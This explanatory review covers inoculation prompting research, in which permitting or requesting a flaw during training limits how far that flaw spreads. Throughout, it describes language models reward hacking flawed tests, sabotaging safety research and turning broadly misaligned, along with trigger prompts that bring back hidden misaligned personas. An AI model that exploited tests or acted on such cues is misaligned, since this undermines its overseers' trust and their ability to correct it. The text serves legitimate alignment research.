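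An engineer could make a CoinRun agent need its instruction by training it with two possible goals, a coin and a gem. Each level would have to contain both objects, because if only the named one were there, the agent could go to whatever object it saw. The objects' positions would also have to vary, or the agent could learn that "coin" means right and "gem" means left, much as some robot arms learned to connect a name with a place.

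When there is a single fixed goal, moving the coin in some training levels helps even without instructions. A goal input is more useful when the goal changes, or when the reward doesn't determine which feature matters. An agent that had followed instructions about many lines and gems of different colours could learn that "line" refers to a shape. It could then choose the red line even if every line in its latest training was yellow.

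Even then, the agent might use its goal input only for the distinctions it covered in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain the choice. They suggest that subtle features of the environment can act as an unintended goal input.

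## Language models trained on one reward under different instructions

In CoinRun, the agent that received the same sentence with every demonstration did not need to learn what the sentence meant. A language model already follows instructions, so it can use such a sentence from the first training step. Researchers can therefore keep the reward or the training examples the same, change only the sentence describing the desired behavior, and then test the model without that sentence.

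The choice of instruction matters most when training encourages behaviour the engineers don't want. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of flawed tests. The model may learn to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. If the prompt asks for a correct program, the model earns the reward by disobeying, and it may learn a general habit of exploiting flaws. If the prompt permits the exploit, the same program follows the instruction, and the model may learn only to comply. Inoculation prompting means permitting or requesting the exploit in the prompt during training and leaving that instruction out afterwards.

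As in CoinRun, the added sentence is usually the same in every training example, but its meaning could still matter because the model already understands it. Or the sentence could serve only as a cue that is present in training and missing in the test.

### Requesting the flaw in the training examples

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first studied a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce answers in Spanish and in capital letters to maths questions. Without an added sentence during training, the model also used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When trained with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", it almost never used Spanish in the test but still often used capitals. Training with a sentence about capitals had the opposite effect.

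In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the sentence to the Spanish half only, the model reliably replied in French.

They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful or deceptive in unrelated conversations. Examples of insecure code or reward hacking can cause it, and Tan's team found that even examples of unpopular taste in art and music can. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the broad misalignment from all three datasets. When tested without the sentence, the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar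 effect in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, where a strongly worded sentence reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn a skill from flawed examples without learning the flaw.

| Training examples | One of the sentences compared | Flaw measured without the sentence |
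|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass only the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case…" | Passing the visible test but failing hidden ones |
| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance means a high score | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | Errors when the pattern is reversed |
| Maths answers that praise a user who is always right | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | Agreeing with wrong solutions |
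| Persuasive but toxic replies from an online forum | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | Harassment score |

The best sentences reduced the flaw in every setting. Two of the four sentences tested on programs left Qwen 2 7B better at writing correct code than before training, even though every training example was an exploit. The model probably learned format and syntax from those examples. In the review task, the misleading pattern was a shortcut like the robots' visual cues, and the best sentence restored most of the accuracy lost to it.

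Small changes in wording can make the instruction much less effective, as happened when "Respond as if" replaced "Behave as if" in the maths task. The method can also reduce agreement without making the model correct the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt this task to rule out shortcuts and found that the method rarely led the model to reject a false claim and give the right answer.

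### Permission during reinforcement learning

In both papers, the model was trained to copy fixed answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead used reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's production training. Models that learned to exploit these environments later sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals in other tests. The main result, as summarized in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), is that when the training prompt called reward hacking acceptable, models still learned to exploit the tests but did not become broadly misaligned. This change to the prompt was the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid's team tried.

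Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and prompts that hinted at the available exploits. In some runs they added a sentence such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. The five runs without such a sentence scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with one scored about the same as models that never learned to exploit the tests.

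An earlier replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. It trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo under six prompts, ranging from forbidding exploits to requesting them. All six runs learned to exploit the tests, and those with permissive prompts learned fastest. On two misalignment evaluations, the models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates. But each prompt had only one run, and there was little misalignment to prevent. A similar run of this model, told not to exploit the tests, averaged only 4.3% across the misalignment evaluations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also found that models can learn exploits without becoming severely misaligned.

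*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often two Qwen models exploited a loophole. During training, the models saw the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." They exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of attempts with the sentence and almost never without it. Permission like this can therefore limit where a model uses an exploit, as well as how far the habit spreads.

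In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a permissive prompt changes both the instruction it is trained under and the answers it learns from. One way to separate these effects is to let the model answer an ordinary prompt, then train it on that answer as if it had been responding to a permissive one. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) developed this approach, called recontextualization. Tan and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing the context can reduce how much models exploit flawed rewards in reinforcement learning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a related idea, with labels that describe how an answer will be evaluated. It aims to teach the model how its behaviour should change under stronger oversight, but has so far tested this only in two small experiments.

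Alex Mallen, who worked on the paper by Wichers's team, points out an apparent conflict about how specific the sentence must be. General permission worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but training on fixed examples worked best with sentences that described the particular exploit. One plausible reason is that when a model writes its own answers under a general permission, it produces exploits that the permission has already made likely. Fixed examples may contain exploits the model would not have chosen, so a general sentence explains them less well.

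### Less left to learn

Tan and colleagues propose that the sentence works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Training on examples minimizes −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the behaviour in the example. The pressure to raise the log odds of that behaviour, log [p/(1 − p)], is

1 − p

If a model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish, the training pressure toward Spanish is 0.99. If the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" raises that chance to 90%, the pressure falls to 0.10, and training changes the weights much less. Capital letters are still unlikely under this instruction, so the model learns to use them as usual.

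Tests with control sentences support this explanation. Tan's team compared a sentence saying that the model's code often has subtle errors with a placebo that also described a coding assistant but did not mention errors. Only the first reduced emergent misalignment. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" also worked poorly, as did a sentence that attributed the high review scores to food instead of ambiance.

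In another experiment, Tan's team first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers with both traits. Using "You are Bob" in this second stage suppressed Spanish about as well as a prompt that named the language. "You are Bob" has no inherent connection to Spanish, so the effect came from what the model had learned in the first stage. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

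If the explanation is right, sentences that bring out more of the behaviour before training should give better protection. Wichers's team found correlations between the two of 0.57 for programs (with Mixtral), 0.57 for agreement with users, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for reviews. But some sentences that brought out a lot of agreement gave little protection. With Qwen 2, no sentence produced exploits before training, yet several still helped. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the behaviour they name. These failures don't refute the explanation, because a sentence could raise the chance of an exploit from one in a million to one in a thousand without producing one in a small sample. Measuring the probability directly would be a better test.

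A member of the project gave a different account in the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the work. He had first expected the method to work by making the instructions agree with the rewarded behaviour, but came to think it works by asking for worse behaviour than the examples show. This removes the pressure in training to strengthen a "reward hacking persona". The experiment on taste fits this account better than the idea of permission, because "You are a malicious, evil assistant" neither permits nor describes a liking for badly tuned recorders, but still prevented the misalignment.

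### The same permission in documents

Jose and Stastny tested whether they could give a model the permission in advance, without a special prompt during reinforcement learning. They generated about 56,000 articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained the model on them. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged in a debate, and approved more of its own exploits.

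After reinforcement learning, however, the models with the documents were more misaligned than those without them, even though nearly the same message had protected the model against misalignment when it was in the prompt. The four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, while the highest score without them was 0.36.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Tan's explanation. The documents made the model quicker to exploit the tests, so the exploits were presumably less surprising, but misalignment increased. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. The documents also caused some misalignment on one evaluation before reinforcement learning began.

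Training on documents could create a new association. The researchers trained another model on about 19,000 documents linking reward hackers with consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. After the model learned to exploit the tests, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning alone had a comparable effect. A larger or more specific set of documents might still override the old association, since this experiment used one model and far less text than pretraining.

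### The sentence as a mere cue

A model can also learn to show a behaviour only when a particular sentence is present, whatever the sentence means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven setups based on the two original papers. They trained models with irrelevant statements, such as the fact that honey never spoils. In several setups, these statements suppressed part of what the model learned, occasionally as much as an inoculation prompt did. Even using one neutral system prompt in training and a different one in the test reduced emergent misalignment.

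To weaken the cue, Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed sentence with up to thousands of rephrasings. Wanted traits that the fixed sentence had suppressed often came back, but so did many unwanted ones. In the setups with insecure code and reward hacking, rephrasing removed most or all of the protection. The cue may not account for all of that protection, because varied wording may also make it harder for the model to learn the intended connection. Irrelevant statements also failed to suppress Spanish or capitals. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation has a real effect, but part of its apparent benefit comes from changing the prompt between training and testing.

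They also point out a problem with very specific sentences. If a sentence requests exactly what every example shows, the model can already produce the answers and has nothing to learn, so training hardly changes it and it keeps its good behaviour.

Later results show a similar trade-off. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared several methods on a sports task with the same three models. The table gives the results for Qwen. Leakage, scored from 0 to 1, is how much of the unwanted trait appears without the training sentence. Retention is how much of the wanted trait remains.

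| Training method | Leakage | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| One fixed sentence on all examples | 0.285 | 19.3% |
| Rephrased sentences | 0.645 | 71.7% |
| Sentence on flawed examples only | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| Specially learned new word | 0.119 | 98.5% |

The fixed sentence suppressed the unwanted trait but also most of the wanted one. Rephrasing the sentence brought back much of both. With Gemma, rephrasing changed little, and with OLMo, the fixed sentence did not reduce leakage at all, so the size of the trade-off depends on the model.

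Adding the sentence only to flawed examples lets the model practise the wanted trait without the cue, but someone must identify those examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that leakage rose as more flawed examples lacked the sentence. Adding it to clean examples by mistake did little harm. The new word did best in the table, but the method failed on the maths task about agreeing with users, even though the model had learned the word well.

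### Behaviour that returns with similar prompts

If training ties a behaviour to a sentence, the behaviour may return when a user writes something similar. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence. The model seemed well behaved with no system prompt but gave misaligned answers after "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

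Another test used a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when questions have a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name in 31% of answers in that format. Training with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" completely or almost completely prevented this in seven of ten runs. But when the researchers put the sentence back, the rate rose to nearly 100% in the nine runs where inoculation had worked. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. A different training sentence had fewer side effects, and the persona returned only with very similar prompts.

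Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that included a sentence requesting wrong answers. When they later added that sentence to other questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. After training on GPT-4.1's own answers, similar and opposite sentences had no effect. Using a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so its risk may be closer to the lower figure, but these experiments did not test reinforcement learning.

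*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a method that uses an invented word. Prompts mentioning a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51. Negating the training sentence often failed to prevent this.

The wording of a prompt only roughly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity that different prompts produce in Qwen2.5 models just before they answer. Prompts whose activity was closer to that of the training prompt brought back more of the behaviour, and this closeness predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The study did not alter the activity, so it doesn't show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

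When "adopt" and "never adopt" have the same effect, the model is using its instruction as a label, much as the robot arms did. The arms could learn how words relate to movements only from demonstrations, and often didn't need to learn it. The language model could already follow both instructions before this training, so the training must have added a cruder association that can override their meaning. Wichers and colleagues saw preliminary signs that inoculation works less well when training lasts longer, and suspect that the model gradually loses its original understanding of the instruction. They suggest mixing in ordinary examples of following instructions to preserve that understanding.
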